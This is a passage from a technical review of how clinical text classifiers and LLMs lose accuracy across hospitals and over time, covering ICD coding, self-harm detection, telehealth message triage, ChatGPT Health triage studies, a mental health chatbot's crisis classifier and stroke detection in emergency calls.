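Some of the errors in Taitung may also be disagreements between coders. Three people coded the Taitung summaries, but the model was trained on codes from the Kaohsiung team. The Kaohsiung coders could have recoded a sample of the Taitung summaries to separate the two effects. If the model had matched their codes much more closely than the local coders' codes, concept shift would be the main cause. Without this test, the score of 0.636 shows how useful the model would be in Taitung but not why it does worse there.

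One result suggests that Kaohsiung's wording was part of the problem. Training BioMistral without near-identical summaries raised its F1 by 0.01 on the later Kaohsiung notes and by 0.06 in Taitung. Repeated summaries probably make a model rely on one hospital's stock phrases, which lowers its accuracy mainly on notes from other hospitals.

*Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* reports a similar loss for a BERT model that assigns injury severity codes. The model's accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, and its F1 from 0.843 to 0.680, when it was tested on 244 patients at an emergency centre in Chongqing, China. The paper calls the decrease slight, but the share of wrong answers nearly tripled.

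### Smaller and uneven losses

Other classifiers lost much less accuracy at a second hospital, and some lost more within their own hospital. In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) studied a system trained on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. The system classifies each patient as seizure-free, still having seizures, or impossible to classify from the note. It also finds the passages that give the frequency of seizures and the date of the last one.

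The classifier agreed with human reviewers most on notes by Pennsylvania's epilepsy specialists. Its agreement was 0.17 lower on notes by other neurologists there and 0.29 lower on notes by doctors outside neurology, but only 0.12 lower on notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. These three samples had 100 notes each, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.12 could be chance, but the difference between 0.29 and 0.12 probably is not.

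A doctor's specialty affects what their notes contain. Reviewers could not classify 8% of the specialists' notes, compared with 35% of those by doctors outside neurology, who may mention epilepsy only briefly before discussing a heart problem. Xie and colleagues found that the classifier was more often right when the text around the key sentence resembled the training notes.

Finding passages worked about as well in Michigan as in Pennsylvania. Agreement for the two kinds of passage was 0.89 and 0.87 in Michigan, and 0.90 and 0.88 in Pennsylvania. The researchers first had to change the software that selects the relevant part of the note, because many Michigan notes lacked the headings it looked for. Even after this change, the selected part contained all the correct information in only 85% of notes. The classifier could not use text that the software left out, which may explain some of its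 loss of accuracy.

The same study shows how a change in prevalence can make a system look better. The system's score for finding the seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on notes by doctors outside neurology than on the specialists' notes. Only 7% of the notes from outside neurology stated a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists'. The system was good at identifying notes that stated no frequency but did worse on notes that stated one.

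Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, found no loss of accuracy between hospitals. They classified the reasons doctors enter when prescribing antibiotics, such as "UTI" or "chest infection", into 11 categories. The best model, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical and clinical text, was trained on data from three hospitals in Oxford. It had an F1 of 0.97 at those hospitals and 0.98 at a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away.

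Yuan and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the model would work elsewhere. All four hospitals serve one county and supply the same regional research database, though the paper does not say whether they share a records system. The text is also short and repetitive. In Oxford, the ten most common entries made up 41% of prescriptions, and "Perioperative Prophylaxis" alone accounted for 20%.

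The Banbury sample may have been easier to classify. GPT-4, which received only instructions and no training examples from Oxford, scored 0.71 in Oxford and 0.86 in Banbury. Since it had not learned from Oxford's data, the rise must come from differences between the samples. The trained model's score was stable, but an easier sample in Banbury could have masked a small loss of accuracy.

Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, trained a model at each of two Boston hospitals and tested it at the other. The model was a logistic regression that used counts of keywords, diagnosis codes and drugs to classify whether a note's author had affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure. When trained at Beth Israel Deaconess and tested at Massachusetts General, it had an AUROC of 0.968, the same as when the researchers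 trained and tested it on data from both hospitals. With the hospitals swapped, the AUROC was 0.927, which means the model ranked a non-case above a case in 7.3% of pairs instead of 3.2%.

Sumsion and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may classify heart failure differently or record different details. The samples also differed, with 1,400 notes from almost as many patients at Massachusetts General and 1,400 notes from 428 patients at Beth Israel. If the model misclassified one note from a Beth Israel patient, it could make the same mistake on that patient's other notes, so the lower score is less certain than a score from 1,400 separate patients would be.

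*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* describes an LLM trained to find 31 heart conditions in scan reports. It reports slightly lower scores at a second site (an average F1 of 0.78 for whether a report mentioned a condition), although the reports there were shorter and the patients had a different mix of conditions.

### Self-harm notes in Melbourne and the country

*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the causes. Their classifier was built to detect self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when a patient arrives at an emergency department. They trained it on Royal Melbourne Hospital notes from 2012 to 2017 and tested it on 316,877 notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km away. Experts labelled every note at both hospitals using the same definitions,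 which largely rules out the differences in coding habits that complicate the Taiwanese results.

AUPRC fell from 0.84 in Melbourne to 0.78 at Latrobe. Sensitivity fell from 79% to 73%, and precision from 79% to 71%. Prevalence cannot explain the lower precision, because self-harm was slightly more common at Latrobe (1.7% of visits compared with 1.4%). If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, precision would have risen to about 82%.

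Spelling and shorthand were not the main cause either. Before classification, the software corrects misspellings and expands abbreviations using a dictionary built from Melbourne notes. After this step, around 75% of Latrobe's vocabulary also occurred in the training notes, up from under 50%. The share for later Melbourne notes was the same.

The two hospitals differed in both their patients and their notes. Latrobe's notes contained more words about taking medicines, such as "panadol", "taken" and "mg", both in self-harm cases and in general complaints. Rozova and colleagues conclude that self-poisoning may be more common than self-injury there. A word like "taken" is less useful for detecting self-harm at Latrobe because many other patients have also taken something. Latrobe's notes were also about twice as long, averaging 277 characters compared with 130 at the other hospital.

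### Why the losses differ

The classifiers that lost the least accuracy had to identify facts stated outright in the note. A doctor who writes "CHF" or "three seizures in the last six months" means much the same thing in any American hospital. The two large losses were in tasks where the model had to choose among many codes, and in ICD coding the right code also depends on local practice. But having more labels also makes a task harder for other reasons, so these studies do not show how much of the difference comes from local practice.

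The type of model sometimes affects how much accuracy is lost. On the same notes and codes, BioMistral kept most of its accuracy in Taitung, while BERT lost nearly all of its precision. But a simple logistic regression did well in Boston, because its most predictive terms were "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", which both hospitals use. A large pretrained model was probably trained on more ways of writing the same thing, which helps most when hospitals use different wording.

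The choice of measure can also make a loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same even if every score at the second hospital is too high or too low. A threshold from the first hospital could then flag far too many patients or too few. The Boston heart failure results are encouraging about ranking, but the AUROC does not show how many errors a fixed threshold would cause.

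Most of these studies tested their models at only one outside hospital. A model that did well at a similar hospital nearby could still fail at another.

### Changes over time

Time alone reduced the self-harm classifier's accuracy only slightly. On 329,655 notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital from 2018 to 2021, the unchanged model had the same AUPRC as before (0.84), and its sensitivity fell from 79% to 76%. Over that period, sensitivity dipped in the first half of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Australia. The mix of words in the notes changed sharply at the same time, and nurses wrote less detailed notes during the pandemic.

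Latrobe's results varied more from one quarter to the next. Precision dropped in early 2017 and recovered in early 2019, while sensitivity declined from the second half of 2020 onward. Around April 2019, when the hospital introduced new records software, the vocabulary of its notes suddenly became more like Melbourne's. A hospital that tested the classifier in only one of those years could have misjudged its accuracy in the others.

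A new disease can also need a label that did not exist when the model was trained. The World Health Organization puts emergency additions to the ICD, including COVID-19, in a chapter whose codes start with U. Dai and colleagues found no codes from this chapter in their Kaohsiung data, although the data run to March 2021. Their model therefore had no COVID-19 codes to learn from.

The biggest change in coding came on 1 October 2015, when the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a list about five times as long. Doctors kept describing diseases the same way, but every note needed new codes. This is an extreme form of concept shift for a coding classifier because all of its old labels become invalid at once.

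Models that take codes as input also lose accuracy over time. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, used insurance claims from patients with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke. They trained a model on data up to the end of 2013 and tracked its AUROC monthly. The AUROC declined gradually at first, then dropped rapidly between October and December 2015.

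The researchers had already translated all ICD-9 codes into ICD-10 with the official conversion tables and kept only the first three characters, which stand for broad categories. This did not fully align the two versions, because 27% of the old codes had no simple equivalent and 3% had none at all. Some categories became about twice as frequent after the switch. A text classifier that supplies codes to a risk model could cause the same problem if its developer updated it to a new ICD version without updating the risk model.

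Smaller revisions happen every year, when the US authorities add some codes and retire others. Liu and Nguyen point out that a model with a fixed list of codes has trouble with these updates, although they did not measure the loss. The loss would be easy to overlook. If a revision replaces a code that makes up 1% of all assignments with two more specific ones, a classifier with the old list will get every one of those cases wrong, but its micro-F1 will fall by no more than 0.01.

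Coding habits can change without a new rule. Dai and colleagues list changes in hospital policy, coder training and billing strategy among the reasons their model may become less accurate. The rise in anaemia codes at some American hospitals shows how fast coding habits can change. By the end of the rise, a classifier trained before it would seem to miss two-thirds of the cases, even if the classifier was right about the patients and the new codes were wrong.

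### Adapting the text and the threshold

The easiest remedies change how software prepares the text and need no new labels. Spelling correction and similar steps raised the self-harm classifier's AUPRC from 0.81 to 0.85 in Melbourne, and the same software, without adjustment, made the vocabulary of Latrobe's notes more like that of the training notes. Removing near-copies from the training data raised the coding model's score in Taitung by 0.06. In the epilepsy study, a short list of phrases such as "interval history" was enough to find the right part of most Michigan notes. These steps help with differences in wording and format, but not when hospitals label the same text differently.

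A hospital can also choose its own threshold. This helps when scores are systematically too high or too low, or when the hospital can tolerate more false alarms than the developer assumed. It would have achieved little at Latrobe, because the classifier's probabilities were still well calibrated there and the Melbourne threshold of 0.32 gave similar precision and sensitivity, as the researchers intended. Changing the threshold would have raised one and lowered the other. The fall in AUPRC, which covers all thresholds, shows that the model had become worse at distinguishing cases from non-cases.

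### Training for hospitals the model has not met

Domain-generalisation methods try to make a model accurate at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Many try to reduce the model's reliance on features that reveal which hospital a record comes from. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method of this kind that raised AUROC by 2.3 percentage points at a hospital left out of training and cut calibration error by 29%. To check that the method worked as intended, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the hospital from the model's internal representation of a patient, and found that this had become much harder.

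In *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for keeping models accurate on data that differ from their training data. When trained on earlier MIMIC-4 patients to predict readmission for those admitted after 2017, a model using none of these methods had an AUROC of 60.6%. Their own method reached 67.3%, close to the 68.5% of a model trained directly on the later patients.

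*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites two less encouraging comparisons. In one, several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across American hospitals, and in the other they failed across years in MIMIC. Lee and colleagues tried two existing methods after the switch to ICD-10, and neither changed the AUPRC for predicting heart failure a year ahead by more than 0.001. Their own method, which gives more weight to earlier patients whose codes resemble the new ones, raised it from 0.591 to 0.597. Half of their patients were cases, so random guessing would score 0.5.

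The larger gains come mostly from papers that introduce a new method, and researchers have a reason to choose tasks and settings that suit their own method. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Its method, tested on data from many intensive care units, helped most at the hospitals that differed most from the training data, so there may be little to gain when a second hospital is similar to the first. Most of this research uses codes and measurements instead of text, so it is only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

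### Training on several hospitals or on local notes

Training on data from more hospitals exposes a model to more ways of writing. Xie and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on reports from four hospitals outperformed models trained on reports from one. In the study of impaired consciousness, a model trained only on Mass General Brigham data had an AUPRC of 0.80 on MIMIC-3, while one trained on data from both sources had 0.87.

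That comparison probably overstates the benefit of variety. The second model had twice as much training data, half of it from the hospital where the researchers tested it, and the two test sets differed. A hospital that contributes notes to a shared model can expect such a gain, but the result does not show how well the model would work at a third hospital.

Pooling data from two hospitals can also produce a less accurate model than training on one hospital's data alone. When Rozova and colleagues combined six years of Latrobe notes with the Melbourne training data, the AUPRC in cross-validation was 0.81. A model trained on the Latrobe notes alone reached 0.85, as good as the original model in Melbourne. If the same words mean different things at two hospitals, a single model can't fit both sets of notes as well as separate models could.

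Local training worked best at Latrobe, but it took a lot of labelling. The model matched Melbourne's performance only when the researchers trained it on all six years of notes. They put the labelling at 6,320 person-hours. At their stated rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, however, that figure covers all ten years, and six years would take about 3,800 hours. Self-harm is rare, so the experts had to read about 190,000 notes from the six years to find about 3,200 cases.

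Labelling takes much less work when cases are common or easy to find. In the antibiotic study, accuracy rose sharply as the number of labelled entries grew from 250 to 1,000 and changed little after that. Sumsion and colleagues used diagnosis codes and prescriptions to pick notes that were likely to mention heart failure, so their reviewers had to read only 1,400 notes per hospital. When a sample is enriched with cases in this way, the developer has to correct the model's probabilities for the true prevalence.

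A hospital should decide how to use an outside model based on how much local data it has. In intensive care data, Londschien and colleagues found that the outside model worked best unchanged when there was very little local data. With more local data, refitting the outside model on local patients worked best. With a large amount, a model trained only on local data did just as well as one that also used outside data.

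Old data can remain useful after a major change. After the switch to ICD-10, Lee and colleagues had only three months of new records for training. A model trained on those alone predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.66 for one that also used reweighted older records. Liu and Nguyen saw the same benefit with text when they added notes with ICD-9 codes. Their model uses code descriptions, so it could in principle score a new code before any hospital has used it, but they did not test this.

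## Sorting telehealth messages and calls by urgency

A classifier that sorts patients' messages by urgency has little text to work with, and no clinician has yet put the complaint into medical terms. The Medicaid patients whose messages Basu and colleagues studied wrote 28 words on average, in everyday language at roughly the reading level of a ten-year-old, whereas the discharge summaries that coding classifiers read run to about 1,500 words. Urgent messages are also rare, and missing one does far more harm than raising a false alarm. The developers of one system in the Medicaid study therefore penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm during training.

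### Thirteen tools on 2,000 messages

The study, published in August 2026, uses text messages that patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio sent to their care network, excluding purely administrative ones. Three physicians independently judged whether each message described a hazard, such as a child's overdose, a pregnancy complication or escalating drug use. When they disagreed, the majority decided. They judged 165 of the 2,000 messages (8.2%) hazardous.

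Seven of the thirteen tools were keyword rules or trained classifiers. Four of these came from the network's own decision support system: a classifier for types of hazard, a tool that recommends an action, and two versions of a controller that learned from rewards and penalties when to raise an alert. The other six were three LLMs, each tested with and without eight labelled examples similar to the message it had to judge. The table's last column gives how many hazards each tool would have caught by chance with the same number of flags.

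| Tool | Hazards caught (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835) | Caught by random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 160 | 1,665 | 151 |
| Controller, set for highest reward | 154 | 1,674 | 151 |
| Action recommender | 70 | 363 | 36 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 70 | 507 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 with examples | 43 | 205 | 20 |
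| Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 36 | 151 | 15 |
| Hazard-type classifier | 11 | 51 | 5 |
| Keyword rules | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| Controller, set for high sensitivity | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples | 4 | 37 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 1 |

Logistic regression flagged 1,825 messages and missed five hazards, a sensitivity of 97%. Picking that many messages at random would have caught about 151 hazards. The model's precision was 8.8%, so a flagged message was only slightly more likely to be hazardous than one picked at random. A clinic that relied on the model could skip 175 messages, five of them hazardous.

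The LLMs instead missed most of the hazards. GPT-5.5 caught 32%, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2%. GPT-5.5 and Claude found about twice as many hazards as random flags would have, so their flags were more informative than the logistic regression's, but a clinic relying on either would miss about seven hazards in ten. Part of the difference comes from each tool's threshold for flagging. At a specificity of about 90%, the trained classifiers caught 13 to 22% of hazards, while Claude and GPT-5.5 with examples caught 22 to 26%.

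Basu and colleagues set a target in advance of at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for a tool that works without a physician. They based this target on the trial of a device that detects diabetic eye disease on its own. None of the thirteen tools met it, and neither did any of 217 voting schemes or 156 two-step combinations. The most balanced voting scheme, which flagged a message if at least three tools did, had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 58%.

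### Clinician review of flagged messages

For tools whose flags a clinician checks, the only target was a minimum sensitivity, between 80% and 95%. Basu and colleagues present two workflows that meet it. The first, a high-recall screen, uses the logistic regression with a stricter threshold. It catches 141 hazards, misses 24 and sends 73% of all messages to a clinician. Under the second, a two-flag rule, a clinician reads every message that at least two of the thirteen tools flag. It catches 155 hazards, misses 10 and sends 88% of messages to a clinician.

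A clinic can easily meet a minimum sensitivity by reading every message, which catches every hazard its clinicians can recognise. A tool is worth having only if the reading it saves outweighs the hazards it misses. The developers' weighting, which gives 1 penalty point for a false alarm and 25 for a missed hazard, offers a way to check this. Reading all 2,000 messages scores 1,835 points, the high-recall screen scores 1,317 + 24 × 25 = 1,917, and the two-flag rule scores 1,601 + 10 × 25 = 1,851. Lower scores are better, so both tools are slightly worse than having none. To be better than no tool, the screen needs a missed hazard to count for less than about 22 false alarms, and the two-flag rule needs it to count for less than about 23. The factor of 25 was a training setting that nobody derived from actual harm, so the calculation shows only how small the benefit is.

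It also assumes that the clinic has time to read everything promptly. Many clinics do not, and for them the order in which they read messages matters more than which ones they can skip. They can reasonably set that order by the number of tools that flag each message.

| Tools that flagged the message | Messages | Hazards | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 244 | 10 | 4% |
| 2–3 | 1,250 | 76 | 6% |
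| 4–6 | 386 | 49 | 13% |
| 7–13 | 120 | 30 | 25% |

If staff began with the messages that four or more tools had flagged, they would find 48% of the hazards in the first 25% of the queue. This order helps patients as long as someone still reads the rest. Basu and colleagues suggest that the 244 messages in the top row could go without action, but one in 24 was hazardous. The clinic would also have to run all thirteen tools on every message.

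### Problems with the Medicaid study

The trained classifiers had only 570 messages to learn from. If hazards were as common in those messages as in the test, there were about 47 of them, spread over some 20 categories. Kaiser Permanente's Northern California region used more than 20,000 labelled messages for its classifier. The Medicaid results are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier with enough data could do.

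The thresholds' poor performance is harder to explain. Basu and colleagues chose the thresholds on 710 separate validation messages, but the controller they set for high sensitivity caught only 4 of 165 hazards in the test. They attribute the poor calibration to a shift between the validation messages and the real population. But they also report randomly splitting messages from the same service and the same three years, which should not produce a large shift. Overfitting to a small sample or a software fault seems at least as likely.

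The tools also ranked the messages surprisingly poorly. Every tool that produced a score had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61, although the three physicians agreed well on which messages were hazardous (a kappa of 0.82). The physicians evidently found something in these messages that the tools did not. Claude and GPT-5.5 caught fewer hazards when they were given labelled examples. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the LLMs applied a narrower idea of a hazard than the physicians did, because the examples should have corrected that.

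The figures for the high-recall screen are probably too favourable. Basu and colleagues say they selected no threshold on the test messages, but the screen's threshold appears to come from a search over those messages. A clinic would have to choose its threshold beforehand, and the controller's results show that a threshold chosen that way can perform badly.

The authors also have ties to the deployed system. Several work at Waymark, which provides care to Medicaid patients, and the lead author publishes the system's code. Although the results are unfavorable to the system, the paper still proposes the system's controller, or an equivalent classifier, as the first-stage screen. In the paper's figures, plain logistic regression caught six more hazards than the better version of the controller and raised nine fewer false alarms.

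Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the study, which tried only one basic instruction per LLM. Its patients also visited emergency departments about four times a year, roughly four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid. So the exact percentages may not hold for another clinic or a newer model. The finding that a tool can do well on invented messages and fail on real ones should carry over, because the same study measured both.

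### Scripted and real messages

Basu and colleagues also ran the LLMs on 41 messages that physicians had written for testing, 27 of them hazardous. The table gives sensitivity.

| | Scripted messages | Real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 with examples | 100% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2% |
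| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples | 74% | 2% |

Examples made Claude and GPT-5.5 perfect on the scripted messages but worse on real ones, so a developer who tested only on scripted messages would have missed the decline.

The researchers suggest that colloquial language, abbreviations and unstated context confused the models, but their counts support only the first of these. Colloquial expressions were three times as common in the real messages as in the test messages, while abbreviations were less common (25% of messages compared with 37%), and so was unstated context (8% compared with 29%). A simpler explanation is that physicians writing test messages have a particular emergency in mind and include the details that identify it, whereas patients may mention the alarming symptom in passing or leave it out.

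Most published tests of LLM triage use invented cases, and many contain a far higher share of emergencies than a real inbox. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 assigned the right urgency to 93% of 150 messages written by two kidney specialists. In the first of two rounds, it recognised 46 of the 50 emergencies and wrongly treated 3 of the other 100 messages as emergencies, so 94% of its emergency labels were correct. If only one message in 100 were an emergency, the same error rates would make only 24% of those labels correct. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an accuracy of 89% for six models on 50 cases, but 25 of those cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

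Newer models still miss some scripted emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers (8%) to high-risk scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. The rate for ChatGPT-5.5 is far below the 68% of hazards that GPT-5.5 missed in the Medicaid messages. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the difference is in the same direction as in the table.

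With enough information, LLMs tend to be too cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of all 786 errors, 97% overstated the urgency. When a case needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 20% of the time. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a clinic could not have used those ratings to find these errors.

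An LLM wrote the test messages and was instructed to include every fact needed to judge urgency. Their median length was 564 words, about 20 times the average Medicaid message. The test therefore measures how well a chatbot judges urgency when given all the necessary facts. Even then, there is often no single right answer, since any two clinicians rating these cases agreed on the urgency level only 63% of the time.

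Real messages are hard to sort even by topic. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognise what patients of a Chinese online hospital wanted, such as a new prescription or an explanation of a test result. The model's F1, weighted by the frequency of each purpose, was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM not trained on the task. On messages from another platform, the scores fell to about 0.58 and 0.39. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by current standards, so a leading LLM might well have done better.

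### ChatGPT Health

Patients also ask chatbots directly how soon they need help. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it had under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

One study tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short case descriptions, each varied in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, it chose C, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

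Those 64 answers come from only four case descriptions, which cover two conditions, each with and without test results. A severe asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounts for the other five. In a supplementary test with stroke, meningitis, a torn aorta and a severe allergic reaction, none of the 128 answers rated the urgency too low. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. It does suggest a weakness with conditions that are dangerous because of how they may develop. In one asthma case, the answer described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

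Recommendations in borderline cases also changed more often when the researchers added a reassuring remark from a relative (13% of answers, compared with 3% otherwise), though not always towards less urgent care.

OpenAI welcomed the research but said people are meant to use the product in a conversation with follow-up questions, according to the health technology outlet DHInsights. Gizmodo reports a similar reply that also called ChatGPT a work in progress. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave out symptoms that the case descriptions stated.

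Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 original cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer, and used two of the six models to convert free-text answers into letters. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases.

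| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | 21% | 50% |

In free text, the models typically told the patient with suspected ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or they could not check them. The LLM judges often scored this advice as C. A physician who reviewed two such answers, one for each condition, considered both safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. This is only one physician's opinion, but it matters because the asthma case accounted for most of the original errors.

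Neither format is reliably safer. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of its 25 letter answers and in all 25 of its free-text answers. A rate measured with one format may therefore not apply to the other.

The retest suggests that the 52% under-triage rate is less likely to be a general property of chatbots, but it does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the basic version of only one of the four emergency cases. Most of its errors came from variants that the retest did not include, and advice that changes with the patient's description or a relative's remark is a problem in itself.

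OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions is reasonable for a chatbot, and 37% of the free-text answers in the retest included a question for the patient. Neither study tested what happens after the patient replies. The argument does not apply to a classifier that sorts an inbox, because the classifier has to label the first message as written.

### Detecting a crisis in a conversation

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with a suicide crisis line number, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared unpredictably. When a patient wrote that they had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers. When the same message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, it appeared in none of 16. Across all 14 case descriptions with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

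The best evidence from real conversations concerns Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself is meant to recognise a crisis and respond to it. A separate safety classifier screens the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. In this classifier, a fast model flags anything suspicious and a slower LLM checks the flags.

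*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 chatbot conversations from September and December 2025. Another LLM searched them for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had still given the user crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations. The remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

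The classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the flagged conversations, even if all 456 of its detections were correct. In one conversation, a user had agreed on a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and for how close they were to it. Later messages contained only the code, and the classifier did not flag them, though the chatbot recognised the code and responded with crisis resources. A classifier cannot catch such a case if it processes messages without the earlier context.

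Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% for the whole system, which is 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800, and without them the rate is about 0.56%. The true rate may be higher, because nobody checked the 19,200 conversations that the LLM did not flag. The search was also stricter in December, when a conversation counted only if the LLM flagged it in at least three of four runs instead of one, so the smaller number of misses that month does not show that the system improved. Most of the authors work for Slingshot AI. The study measured whether users received crisis resources, but not whether they used them or came to harm.

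A general chatbot may be a weaker second layer. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, which tested chatbots on written cases, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

### Recognising stroke in emergency calls

Software can also classify phone calls once it has turned speech into text. Stroke is a good target because treatment works best within hours and operators miss some cases. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. A speech recognition model transcribes the call, a text classifier analyses the transcript, and another model estimates stroke risk from the patient's medical history and prescriptions. The system combines both results into one probability.

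In a test on 2,980 calls, 684 of them about strokes, the system caught 551 strokes, missed 133 and raised 468 false alarms, giving a sensitivity of 81%, a specificity of 80% and a precision of 54%. The precision is misleading because strokes are much rarer in practice than in the test, where they made up 23% of calls. The Bergen centre receives about 56,000 emergency calls a year, and its operators were the first to assess 831 stroke patients over two years, or about 415 a year. At the measured error rates, the system would catch about 335 of these and raise about 11,300 false alarms, so its precision would be around 3%. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more strokes. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 and did not try to optimise it.

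An earlier Danish model, which Iversen and colleagues cite, had a lower sensitivity (63%) but a precision of 25% in a test on more than 340,000 incidents. Because that test did not concentrate the strokes in the same way, its precision is a better guide to what a dispatch centre can expect. For comparison, when operators in Oslo suspected a stroke, they were right about 16% of the time.

It is unclear how the system compares with Bergen's operators, because Iversen and colleagues have not yet tested both on the same calls. The operators' sensitivity is 63% if only the official code for a suspected stroke counts, and 77% if suspicions they typed as free text count too. Of 14 strokes that operators had missed, the text classifier recognised six, and adding the patient's medical history raised the number to nine. The sample is tiny, but these are the cases in which an alert could change a patient's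 treatment. The operator would still have to act on the alert, and a randomised trial in Copenhagen tested whether operators do so for cardiac arrest.

### Call handlers, nurses and rule-based software

The people these tools would replace or assist also make mistakes, and England's NHS 111 phone service shows how large those mistakes are. Call handlers without medical training answer first and ask questions from a rule-based program called NHS Pathways. About half of the callers then speak to a clinician, usually a nurse, who reassesses the urgency using different software.

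Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 calls that went through both steps and checked who attended an emergency department within 24 hours.

| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Callers judged to need care within 2 hours | 71% | 20% |
| Share of these who attended an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
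| Share of all attenders they had put in this group | 78% | 49% |
| Share of all attenders judged to need care within 6 hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |

The call handlers' results resemble those of the high-recall screen for Medicaid messages. They put 71% of callers in the most urgent group, which included 78% of those who later went to an emergency department, not much better than chance. The clinicians' precision was more than twice as high, but they missed more patients. Clinicians had told 19% of the patients admitted to hospital within 24 hours that they did not need care within six hours.

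The comparison is unfair to the call handlers in two ways. The data exclude callers whom the handlers sent straight to emergency care or advised to look after themselves, so only the less obvious cases remain. The clinicians also spoke to the patients last, and some patients probably went to hospital because a clinician told them to, which makes the clinicians' judgement look right.

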